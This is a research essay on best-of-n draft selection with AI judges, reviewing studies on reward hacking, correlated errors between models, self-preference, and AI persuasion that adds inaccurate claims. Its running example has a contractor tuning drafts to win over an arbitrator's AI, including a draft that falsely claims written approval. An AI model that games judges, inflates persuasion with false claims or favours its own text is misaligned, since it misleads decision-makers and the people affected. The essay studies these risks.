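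Falls of this kind seem to be uncommon on real data. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of reward model and task, with 32 answers per prompt, and found few failures at the top of the ranking, all in code generation. They also used four reward models to choose among up to 256 answers to mathematics problems. When the models were given both the question and the answer, accuracy never fell by a statistically supported amount. When they were given only the answer, accuracy for one of the four peaked at 4 answers instead of 64, and by 256 answers it was six percentage points below that peak.

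The fall disappeared when the researchers put the question back with its content masked, so it probably came from the unfamiliar format rather than from the missing information alone. This fits the account of extremal Goodhart, and the same problem could arise when a reward model trained on chatbot answers scores a long statement of claim. But these tasks all have answers that a computer can check, and no test can rule out a fall beyond the largest number of drafts it included.

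### Four curves, and a way to choose n

Khalaf and colleagues describe four possible patterns in the gold score, including a rise followed by a fall. Which one occurs depends on how the gold score changes at the two ends of the selector's ranking.

- If it rises with rank at both ends, more drafts always help.
- If it rises at the bottom and falls at the top, the gold score peaks and then declines, which they call reward hacking.
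- If it falls at the bottom and rises at the top, the gold score gets worse at first and recovers later. They call this reward grokking.
- If it falls at both ends, even the second draft does harm.

All but the first of these appeared to some extent when they trained small proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons and used them to choose among as many as 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Reward hacking was more pronounced when a quarter of the training labels were wrong, and more visible with less training data. The gold score fell from the start with some proxies, while with a few it stayed flat or declined over a long range and then suddenly improved.

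They also present a theorem, called "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", that as the number of drafts grows, the gold score either moves in one direction only or has exactly one turning point. This is too broad as stated, because it covers any gold score with an upper and lower limit. Suppose the drafts a selector ranks in the top 0.01% are good, the rest of the top 1% are bad, the rest of the top 10% are good, and all others are bad. Choosing from ten drafts would usually yield a good one, from 1,000 a bad one, and from 100,000 a good one, which makes two turning points. Gui and colleagues prove a correct version, in which the best-of-n curve can't have more turning points than the curve of gold score by rank. If gold score by rank has a single peak, the best-of-n curve either has a single peak too or keeps rising. The word "inevitability" is also easy to misread, because a fall is certain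 only when the gold score declines at the very top of the ranking.

For the single-peaked case, Khalaf and colleagues offer a method called HedgeTune for finding the best number of drafts, n. It needs a sample of texts with both proxy and gold scores. HedgeTune replaces each proxy score with its percentile, u, uses the weights n·uⁿ⁻¹ to calculate the expected gold score for any n, and finds the n at which the slope of that expected score is zero. In their simplest example, the gold score is proportional to u¹²(1−u), which rises until about the 92nd percentile and then falls to zero at the top. The expected gold score is then proportional to n/[(n+12)(n+13)], which peaks at 12 or 13 drafts. On a scale where the best possible draft gets 1, a single draft averages 0.19, the best of 12 averages 0.68 and the best of 100 averages 0.27. At 156 drafts, the average is back to that of a single draft.

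A company can pay for a few thousand careful ratings and use the resulting n for years, but a contractor in arbitration can't get gold scores this way because it can't ask the arbitrator to rate sample drafts. If the contractor had a good simulation of the judge, it would have little reason to use any other selector. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) analyses pessimistic selection, an alternative to ordinary best-of-n that marks down drafts whose scores are uncertain, which is discussed later with the other countermeasures.

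### Prompted judges

Most of this evidence comes from reward models, but a contractor is more likely to ask an ordinary chatbot for a rating. In *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026), Halder and Pehlevan study that case with a deliberately simple model. Each answer is a single number, and the truth and the judge's ideal answer are two different numbers. The judge's score falls with the squared distance between an answer and the judge's ideal. As the number of samples grows, best-of-n picks answers closer to that ideal, and the error approaches the squared distance between the ideal and the truth.

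More samples always help when the selector's preferences are close to the arbitrator's, but when they are far apart, there can be a best finite number. For example, suppose drafts average 7 pages, the arbitrator prefers 9, and the selector scores 12-page drafts highest. Choosing among a few drafts then moves the filed statement toward 9 pages, but choosing among hundreds moves it past 9.

They also derive a result that doesn't depend on this simple set-up. It applies to a softer kind of selection, in which a draft's chance of being picked rises with its score and a "temperature" T controls how strongly. For k samples and weak selection (a high T), the expected error changes by approximately

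(1 − 1/k) · Cov(error, score)/T + (1 − 1/k)(1 − 2/k) · Cov(error, squared deviation of score)/2T²

Cov stands for covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. The first term lowers the error if high scores go with small errors, but it can't produce a turning point. The second term raises the error if bad drafts get more extreme scores than good ones, which can produce a turning point. This is the same mechanism as in the contest between accurate and inaccurate drafts. The second term is zero for two drafts, so in this approximation erratic scoring does harm only from the third draft on.

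In a test with real models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered grade-school mathematics problems and Mistral-7B, given only a short prompt, rated the answers from 0 to 10. The error was lowest at a finite number of samples, as the theory predicts for a poor judge, but selecting answers by these ratings raised accuracy by only about 1%. Selecting them with a model trained to check each step of the reasoning raised accuracy from 77% to 87%, and the error fell almost steadily as the number of samples grew. Halder and Pehlevan describe the agreement with their theory as qualitative.

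The prompted judge's ratings also depended heavily on its instructions. In one example, an answer had the right final number but a mistake in the arithmetic. The judge gave it 0 with a short prompt and 5 with a detailed one. Still, better instructions may not fix a judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes six rounds of adjusting a judge of code quality and comparing its ratings with expert labels for 54 software repositories. The judge's performance reached a plateau that stricter definitions and extra checks did not overcome. It improved when the judge had to write its reasons before its score, but its ratings still matched the experts' exactly only 52% of the time.

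Prompted judges often give tied ratings, which may reduce overoptimization. When many drafts share the top rating, the strange ones that a more finely graded selector would pick from the top 0.1% have no advantage over the rest. But the gain from selection also stops early.

### Persuasive prose

None of these experiments used a statement of claim, a grant application or any other long persuasive text. The gold score was either correctness on problems with checkable answers or a reward model's score for chatbot answers. Aouad and colleagues used 128 test prompts, only 8 of which had a creative-writing tag, and left tests with human preferences to future work. Persuasive texts probably also have turning points, since the mathematics doesn't depend on the subject of the text. But α, β and the shape of the ranking's top end have to be measured, and nobody in this line of research has measured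 them for persuasive texts.

The little evidence on prose suggests that the top-ranked text can be the wrong choice there too. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), four language-model judges compared writing by human experts with writing by the model Muse Spark 1.1. On stories and Wikipedia text, three of the judges favoured the experts, while a weaker one, Qwen3.5-27B, favoured Muse Spark. On sections of research papers, all four favoured the experts. A judge can evidently favour the worse text in one genre and choose correctly in another. In *LitBench* (2025), judges' accuracy in predicting which of two pieces of creative writing people preferred ranged from 58% to 73%. So a turning point measured on chatbot answers may be a poor guide for legal prose, even with the same selector.

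A contractor's selector and an arbitrator's AI system may also resemble each other more closely, or in different ways, than the proxies and gold models in these experiments. Gao and colleagues trained their proxies directly on the gold model's labels, and they mention correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not transfer. If the selector and the arbitrator's system both overrate confident legal prose, the system's score may keep rising with the number of drafts long after the selected draft's merit has begun to fall. An experiment that uses one model as a stand-in for the truth can't detect this, because it counts any mistakes the two models share as successes.

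The biggest difference may be intent. Gao and colleagues' writer model was not trying to get a high score, and high-scoring oddities like the tornado answer turned up by accident. They warn that their formula may break down once models can manipulate the score. A contractor can tell a present-day assistant that an AI system will read the statement and ask it to write accordingly. Choosing the best of n drafts can make any kind of text at most n times as likely, which gives some protection against rare tricks. But if the instructions make a trick appear in half the drafts, that protection is gone, and two or three drafts may be enough to find a version that works.

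## Does the draft one model prefers also win with the judge who decides?

How much the contractor gains with the deciding judge depends on ρ, the correlation between the selector's scores and the judge's across drafts of the same text. Researchers usually report how well a language-model judge agrees with other raters across thousands of different prompts, and that figure can greatly overstate ρ for someone choosing among 16 versions of one statement of claim.

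### Ranking versions of one text

Landesberg measured the difference on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put questions to anonymous chatbots. Each prompt had four answers of broadly similar quality. Two came from the same Llama model, one from that model with different instructions, and one from a larger Llama. GPT-5 rated every answer from 0 to 100, and each answer also had a reference score that stood in for its true quality. The correlation between rating and reference score was 0.47 across all answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt.

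Submitting the top-rated answer captured 21% of the gain that a perfect selector would have made over a random pick. The top-rated answer was the best of the four 32% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

The overall correlation is higher because prompts differ. Some questions get good answers from every model and others get poor ones, and most judges can tell which are which. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the ratings and 81% in the reference scores. Those shares imply that differences among answers to the same prompt contribute only about 0.06 of the 0.47. The rest comes from agreement about which prompts got good answers, which doesn't help a writer who has only one prompt. Similarly, the contractor's selector and an arbitrator's AI system could agree closely about which of a hundred construction claims are strong but hardly agree about which of 16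 drafts presents one claim best.

Easy comparisons inflate the figures too. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each prompt, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and the share of the possible gain achieved rose from 21% to 67%, with the same judge. So a vendor's claim that its model agrees with experts 80% of the time means little without knowing how different the texts were.

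If the scores followed bell curves, selection would capture a share of the possible gain equal to the correlation among drafts, which is 27% here. The actual share was 21%, and Landesberg attributes the shortfall mainly to tied ratings. In a sample of 500 prompts, at least two of the four answers tied for the top rating 99% of the time. Averaging five separate ratings of each answer cut the rate of ties to 29% but raised accuracy only from 48% to 51%, so most of the weakness was in the judgments themselves.

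Asking which of two answers is better reduced ties from 60% to 4% on 7,000 pairs and raised the captured share of the possible gain from 21% to 61%. The pairs included 500 with a deliberately bad answer, which helps both figures. But the advantage did not carry over to choosing among four answers. When Landesberg had the judge compare every pair among the four, GPT-4.1-mini captured 12% of the possible gain, against 26% with ordinary ratings, and GPT-5 captured 69%, against 80%. These tests used only 100 and 40 prompts. Still, they give a contractor with 16 drafts little reason to compare all 120 possible pairs, though comparing two finalists may be worthwhile.

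How well other models did varied a great deal. Landesberg tested five of them on a shared sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Correlation overall | Correlation among answers to one prompt | Share of possible gain captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

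For the contractor's 16 drafts, the average gain with the judge would be 0.41 standard deviations if ρ were 0.23, and 1.24 if ρ were 0.70.

The 21% probably measures agreement with a model's ratings, not people's. Landesberg used the reference scores that came with the data. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes what appears to be the same data, with 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts and the same five sources of answers, and its reference scores are ratings by GPT-5. If GPT-5 produced both sets of scores behind the 0.27 correlation, then it barely reproduces its own ranking of similar answers. GPT-5.2's lead in the table may also be partly due to its close relation to GPT-5.

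The test that most resembles the contractor's situation was very small. One Llama model wrote four answers to each of 24 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini chose among them, and GPT-5.2 provided the reference scores. Among answers to the same prompt, the two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.29, but GPT-4.1-mini's choices captured only 2% of the possible gain. With 24 prompts, such a small gain could easily be bad luck. It might also be small because all the drafts came from one model, since such drafts tend to be more alike and harder to rank.

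### Steady gains up to 40 drafts

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) makes the same kind of selection look much better. The study used 200 medical and 200 scientific open-ended questions. Two small models wrote up to 40 answers to each question. Two larger models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, rated each answer from 0 to 100, and a third, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the highest-rated answer.

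The selected answer beat a single unselected one in all 32 combinations of writer, selector, subject and number of drafts. On a 100-point scale, the average gain was 7.8 points with 4 drafts and 17.2 points with 40, which is 2.2 times as large. If scores follow a bell curve and ρ is constant, the gain should be 2.1 times as large, because the expected maximum rises from 1.03 to 2.16 standard deviations. So the selectors were, on average, about as reliable at the top of the ranking as lower down, and there was no sign of a turning point by 40 drafts.

 

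Selection probably worked so much better here because the selectors had the grader's criteria. Each question came with a rubric, a weighted list of points that a good answer should cover, and both the selector and the grader read it. Landesberg's judge had only general instructions to consider helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness. Neither study tested this explanation by comparing selection with and without a rubric.

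The drafts also left more room for improvement. The models that wrote them had 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, and their single answers averaged between 26 and 55 points out of 100, depending on the model and subject. When some drafts miss half the rubric and others cover most of it, a selector can find a better one without fine judgment. The answers in Landesberg's study came from much larger models and were harder to tell apart. The two studies also measure success differently, so a gain of 17 points could still be a modest share of the gain from a perfect selector.

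Zhang and colleagues call their grader independent, and it did not take part in the selection. But it is a larger language model from the same family as one of the selectors, and no people graded the answers. A tendency that all three models share, such as crediting an answer for a criterion it mentions but doesn't really address, would raise the grades along with the ratings.

A grant applicant whose funder publishes its scoring criteria is in much the same position as these selectors. The contractor is closer to Landesberg's case, because arbitrators don't publish scoring criteria for statements of claim.

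### Merit, shared bias and private bias

A high score from a second model could mean that the draft is good or that both models overrate the same things. A simple way to separate these is to treat the selector's score as the sum of three independent parts:

- merit;
- shared bias, meaning whatever language models in general reward apart from merit, perhaps confident legal prose;
- private bias, which only this selector has.

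As an invented example, suppose merit accounts for 25% of the variance in the selector's scores among the contractor's drafts, shared bias for 35% and private bias for 40%. If all three parts follow bell curves, selection raises each in proportion to its share of the variance. The best of 16 drafts scores 1.77 standard deviations above average with the selector, of which 0.44 comes from merit, 0.62 from shared bias and 0.71 from private bias.

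If a different but similar model decides, its scores contain the same merit and shared bias, plus a private bias of its own. Selection did not affect that private bias, which averages out to zero. The judge's score therefore rises by 0.44 from merit and 0.62 from shared bias, or 1.06 standard deviations in total. On the contractor's 10-point scale, where a standard deviation is about 1.2 points, the selector's score rises by 2.1 points and the judge's by 1.3, of which 0.5 comes from merit.

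| Deciding judge | Average rise in the judge's score | Chance that the judge rates the draft above a fresh one | Part of the rise due to merit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model, giving identical scores | 1.77 | 94% | 0.44 |
| A similar model | 1.06 | 79% | 0.44 |
| A person with none of the models' biases | 0.44 | 62% | 0.44 |

The last row assumes that merit also makes up a quarter of the variance in the person's scores, and that the person's own tastes make up the rest. The last column, in units of the selector's score, is the same in every row because the contractor files the same draft whoever decides. The gain is 0.88 in standard deviations of merit itself. Changing the judge affects only how much bias is rewarded along with merit. Bias accounts for 58% of the rise in the judge's score when the judge is a model similar to the selector, and 75% when it is the same model.

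A contractor who can select drafts with the judge's own model therefore gains the most, but learns the least about whether the statement has improved. In practice the rise would be somewhat below 1.77, because a model can rate the same text differently on different runs, and an arbitration system has its own instructions and also reads the owner's papers. If 0.15 of the 0.40 in the example were random variation between runs, the rise would be 1.50. Using an older version of the judge's model would probably reduce the rise too, since successive versions can reach different verdicts on the same file.

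Human judges' preferences are harder to predict. They may share some of the models' preferences, such as one for clear structure, and their scores would then rise by more than 0.44 standard deviations. They may also dislike what the models reward, as an arbitrator might after reading thousands of pages of confident boilerplate. If that dislike were as strong as the models' preference, the contractor's selected draft would on average score 0.18 standard deviations lower than a single unselected one. In this example, selection stops helping when the dislike is about 71% as strong as the models' preference.

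One of Landesberg's smaller tests used 300 prompts from HelpSteer2, a collection of answers with human ratings. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation between a judge's scores and the ratings was 0.62, and choosing between two answers captured half the possible gain, much better than in the last row of the table. But on 512 mathematics problems, where the scores were compared with whether the answer was correct, the correlation was only 0.30. By the arithmetic of the example, merit would then make up 0.09 of the variance in the judge's scores, so the quarter assumed there may be too high for some tasks.

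More drafts don't change these proportions. With 100 drafts instead of 16, the selector's score rises by 2.51, a similar judge's by 1.51 and the merit part by 0.63. A turning point would require something this model leaves out, such as drafts with heavy-tailed errors. The contractor can improve the proportions a little by averaging the ratings of several selectors, which cancels part of their private biases. With three similar models, the judge's rise goes from 1.06 to 1.24 and the merit part from 0.44 to 0.52. Even an unlimited number would give only 1.37 and 0.57, because averaging doesn't remove a bias they all share.

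### How much bias models share

Researchers have not measured these three parts for persuasive drafts. They have measured how much different models' mistakes overlap, which is evidence of how much bias is shared and how much is private. In the example, the correlation between two models' errors is the shared bias divided by the total bias, 0.35/0.75, or about 0.47.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In a larger comparison of 349 models, with mostly ten options per question, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks. Models from the same company agreed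 more, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, a task much closer to the contractor's. They defined each model's error as its rating minus a human rating. The errors of a typical pair of models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. This probably overstates the models' shared bias, because if the human rater was unusually harsh on one résumé, every model appears to have overrated it.

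Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used a more reliable reference, the majority view of 100 human annotators per item. Nine models from seven families read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first supported the second, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. With k judges and an average correlation r, the number of independent votes is k/[1 + (k−1)r]. That gives 2.2 votes for these nine judges, and adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise it above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The same calculation for human annotators gave 5.8 votes. If nine chatbots all recommend draft 4, the contractor therefore has much less confirmation than nine independent opinions would provide.

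Using a model from another family helps only a little. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested 15 open models on true and false claims, mostly by reading the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the models it rose slightly.

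Their formula explains why. If two models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and their errors have correlation r, both accept a false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + r√[p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂)]

Draft 9 falsely states that the owner approved all three orders in writing. If the selector and the judge each accepted 20% of such statements and their errors were independent, both would accept one 4% of the time. That rises to 9.8% if their errors have a correlation of 0.36, and to 8.2% if the correlation is 0.26. Once the selector has accepted the statement, the chance that the judge does too is 49% at the higher correlation and 41% at the lower, compared with 20% if their errors were independent. Halving both error rates while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would reduce the 9.8% to 4.2%, a larger drop than changing model families would produce.

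The measured correlations can replace the invented one in the example, keeping merit at a quarter of the variance and 16 drafts:

| Source of the error correlation | Correlation | Implied rise in a similar judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Gorbett and colleagues, different families | 0.26 | 0.79 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, same family | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| Kohli, nine judges | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| Kim and colleagues, résumé ratings | 0.65 | 1.30 |

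In every row, the gain in the judge's score is larger than the 0.44 that merit accounts for and smaller than the 1.77 gain in the selector's score. These conversions are rough because the correlations come from comparing different items, and Landesberg's results show how misleading such correlations can be for versions of one text. Two of the studies also marked answers only as right or wrong, whereas a judge of drafts gives graded scores.

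The overlap also affects which writer a judge favours. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key. They measured the similarity of two models by how much more often the pair gave the same answer than their accuracy would predict. Every judge gave higher marks to models more like itself, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored 51% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

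Like Kim and colleagues, Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. If this continues, a draft chosen by one good model should transfer better to another. This would be partly good, because more accurate models track merit more closely. But a growing share of the remaining errors would be ones that the contractor's selector and the arbitrator's system both make, and the contractor couldn't detect them from either score. Experiments with debating models that face unfamiliar judges test transfer more directly, and are covered under the question of whether an opponent helps.

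### When the model that wrote the text also judges it

The choice of model might also matter because of self-preference, a model's tendency to favor its own writing. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) started with 2,245 résumés that people had written before chatbots became common. Nine models each wrote a new summary for every résumé, based on the rest of its contents. Each model then compared its own summary with the human one, without seeing who wrote which, and chose the stronger.

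Eight of the nine models preferred their own summaries. They chose their own more often than the human one by 26 to 98 percentage points, where a 98-point gap means choosing their own 99% of the time. Some of this preference could be deserved, since a model may write a better summary than a job seeker does. Xu and colleagues therefore adjusted for length, vocabulary, tone and similar features, and the gap for the larger models was still between 67 and 82 points. Because these features measure quality imperfectly, the researchers also asked 18 people to compare samples for three of the models. Even where people thought the human summary was better, the models consistently chose their own. This check was small, with three people and 30 pairs for each comparison.

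The models did not consistently prefer their own summaries to other models'. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own over GPT-4o's by 28 points, but GPT-4o also favoured DeepSeek-V3's over its own, by 39 points. Llama 3.3 70B had little preference either way. In the human comparisons, none of the three showed a statistically significant preference for its own summaries over another model's once quality was taken into account. Much of the apparent self-preference in the comparison with human writing may therefore be a preference for how language models write in general. In the example, an applicant could benefit from this shared bias without knowing which model the employer uses.

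The advantage could be large in practice. Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. In each simulation, five candidates with human-written summaries and five with summaries written by the evaluating model competed for four interviews. Candidates with the model's summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation. Job seekers more often have a chatbot polish their own paragraph than write a new one. When the researchers tested polished paragraphs, the preference was generally weaker but remained for most models.

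When models rank applicants similarly, each applicant also has fewer independent chances. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the employers' rankings had been unrelated, the figure would have been 0.3%.

Self-preference matters less in best-of-n than you might expect from these numbers. All 16 of the contractor's drafts come from the same assistant, so a judge that favors that assistant's style scores all of them higher, and the first draft already gets most of the benefit. Self-preference starts to affect the choice when the drafts have different authors. Suppose the contractor's site manager writes a plain account of the conversation about the third order, and the contractor asks the assistant whether to file that account or one of its own drafts. The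 hiring results suggest that the assistant would usually recommend its own, sometimes when a human arbitrator would have preferred the site manager's. A similar problem arises in essay experiments where one model both edits and grades, and with ordinary writing assistants.

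## What happens to accuracy when text is selected for persuasiveness?

Selecting drafts for predicted persuasiveness makes a text more accurate only if the more persuasive drafts also tend to be more accurate. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with real people. Best-of-n selection with two open models produced text that changed more opinions and contained a slightly larger share of inaccurate claims.

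### Choosing each reply for its effect

The three experiments involved 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed the position with a language model instructed to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had no such conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings, in points.

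The researchers built the selector by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a person's opinion would move. For each reply, the chatbot wrote 12 candidates in one experiment and 20 in another, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. Unlike most reward models, this selector was trained on measured opinion changes in people much like the participants.

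With two open Llama models, choosing among 12 replies raised the persuasive effect by 2.32 points, from a baseline of 7.3, while the share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 points. The smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as a much larger version of GPT-4o.

Frontier models, the most capable commercial ones, gained only 0.63 points on average, from a baseline of 9.8. They gained nothing in the experiment with 12 candidates and 0.80 points in the one with 20. The extra candidates can't explain much of that difference, because going from 12 to 20 raises the expected best score only from 1.63 to 1.87 standard deviations. Some of the models also differed between the two experiments.

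Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that frontier models write more consistent replies, which leaves the selector less to choose from. They also note that their selector chose only among replies written under the same instructions, and that choosing among replies written under different instructions would probably work better.

Selection made the text more persuasive but less accurate, and the selector did not score accuracy. This isn't overoptimization, because the gold score, persuasion, did not fall. Persuasion showed no sign of having peaked, but testing a single value of n isn't enough to locate a turning point.

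A very weak link between persuasiveness and inaccuracy is enough to produce a drop in accuracy of this size. If scores follow a bell curve, the shift in accuracy, in standard deviations, is the expected maximum times the correlation, the same rule that gives the gain with a judge. If the share of accurate claims varied among candidate replies with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a correlation of −0.07 would lower it by about 2.3 points with 12 candidates and about 3.5 points with 100. As candidates were added, accuracy would keep falling as slowly as the score rises.

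### More claims, and more false ones

To measure accuracy, the researchers had GPT-4o extract 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations. A version of the model with web search rated each claim from 0 to 100, and claims rated above 50 counted as accurate. On a sample of 198 messages, the model's ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers. By this measure, 81% of all the claims were accurate.

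Hackenburg and colleagues attribute much of the persuasion to information density, the number of checkable claims in a conversation. Of the eight sets of instructions they tested on the models, the one that asked for facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions to tell stories, appeal to the listener's moral values or draw out the listener's views first were less effective. Across the eight sets, each additional claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of persuasion.

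Models that made more claims were less accurate. When told to use facts, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, and the share of accurate claims dropped from 78% to 62%. The study doesn't establish why, but a model that has already used the best-known facts on a topic may have to add ones it reproduces less reliably.

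Selection moved the open models in the same direction, adding 1.15 claims per conversation. Across the experiments, conversations averaged 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate. Starting from those averages, selection would raise the number of accurate claims from about 4.7 to 5.5 and the number of inaccurate ones from about 0.9 to 1.2. Inaccurate claims would therefore increase by a larger percentage than accurate ones.

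But information density probably explains only part of the gain from selection. At 0.30 points per claim, 1.15 extra claims would add about 0.35 points, or 15% of the 2.32-point gain. The selector may also have picked claims that were better phrased or more relevant to what the participant had just written. The 0.30 figure comes from comparing different instructions, so it may not apply exactly to replies chosen under the same instructions.

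Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found a closer link between the number of claims and persuasion. They compared newer AI models with several groups of people, including champion debaters, in text conversations about UK policies. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims per conversation explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75%.

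The AI models made about 37 claims per conversation and had an effect 4.1 points larger than that of debaters who had trained against them. When the researchers held the models to the debaters' message length and writing speed, the number of claims fell to about 12 and the advantage disappeared. This doesn't isolate the effect of claims, because the messages also became shorter and slower. But in a separate analysis, the number of claims tracked persuasion more closely than word count did.

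Participants in the 2026 experiments hardly noticed inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. The feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

The researchers offer three possible reasons why text with more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person, or people may treat a long list as a sign of a strong case. Under the last explanation, padding a statement would help a contractor only if the arbitrator didn't check what the extra claims prove.

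A longer list of claims is more likely to include a false one, even if each claim is as reliable as before. Suppose 96% of the claims that the contractor's assistant writes are accurate, and errors occur independently. A statement with 20 claims then has a 56% chance of containing at least one false claim, and one with 30 claims has a 71% chance. If accuracy also falls to 94%, the chance for 30 claims is 84%.

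### Does falsehood itself persuade?

False claims could contribute to the extra persuasion, or they could be a by-product of making more claims. Four comparisons from the 2025 experiments help distinguish these explanations.

| Change | Persuasive effect, in points | Share of accurate claims, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best of 12 replies (Llama) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o | +3.50 | −12.53 |
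| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations (Llama) | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| Telling the model to fabricate information (Llama) | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.51 |

The instruction to fabricate lowered accuracy by about as much as selection did, but it didn't make the model significantly more persuasive. None of the three experiments showed that conditions with more inaccurate claims were more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. Both results suggest that inaccuracy is a by-product rather than what persuades people.

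Accuracy fell by only 2.5 points in the fabrication test, so the test can't show what would happen if a model invented most of its evidence. It also covered political positions, and people can usually find true facts to support either side of those.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) studied a case in which true facts mostly favour one side. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a fact-checking model rated 91% of these theories as false. GPT-4o then argued for or against the theory. With permission to lie, it raised belief by 11.9 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 points when arguing against it.

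In another experiment, the researchers told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it argued for the theory, the share of its claims that were clearly false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and its effect fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. When it argued against the theory, only 4.5% of its claims had been clearly false without the instruction, and its effect hardly changed, at 11.0 points. The two experiments used separate groups of people, and the instruction may have made the model argue less forcefully as well as more accurately. Still, the size of the difference suggests that much of the model's effect came from false claims when it argued for a false position.

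The two sets of findings are compatible. An advocate with plenty of true material gains little from false claims, while one whose position is false may depend on them. In the payment dispute, the contractor has signed orders for two of the three pieces of work, so a ban on false statements would barely weaken the argument for those two. The third order was oral, and draft 9 does well with the judge because it falsely claims that the contractor has written approval. Selection for persuasiveness is therefore most likely to damage accuracy where the documents are weakest, but nobody has tested best-of-n separately on strong and weak positions.

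In the first of Costello and colleagues' experiments, which used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, participants rated the quality of arguments for conspiracy theories higher than that of arguments against them, with averages of 4.11 and 3.84 on a scale from 1 to 5. Their ratings would not have protected them from being misled, and a selector trained on such ratings would tend to select the misleading text.

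### Training on what an audience prefers

Developers can also use an audience's choices to retrain the model that writes the text. El and Zou (2025) did this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small open models, Qwen and Llama. Each model wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people, who chose between two versions of each text. El and Zou then trained the model on the version the majority preferred.

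The table gives the results for a second method, which also trained the model to predict the audience's comments. The first column of figures shows how far the trained model's win rate against the untrained one exceeded 50%. The others show the share of texts that GPT-4o flagged as misrepresenting a product (for sales) or as disinformation (for the other two tasks).

| Task and model | Gain in win rate, in points | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
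|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | +0.52 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | +5.93 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | +3.04 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | +4.87 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | +7.51 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | +2.43 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Approval rose in all six cases and inaccuracy in five, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The false details were often small and specific. One product description for a watch case did not mention the material, and the trained model wrote that the case was silicone. A news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model's post gave the number as 80. An assistant drafting a construction claim could make the same kind of error by adding a date or quantity that isn't in the invoices.

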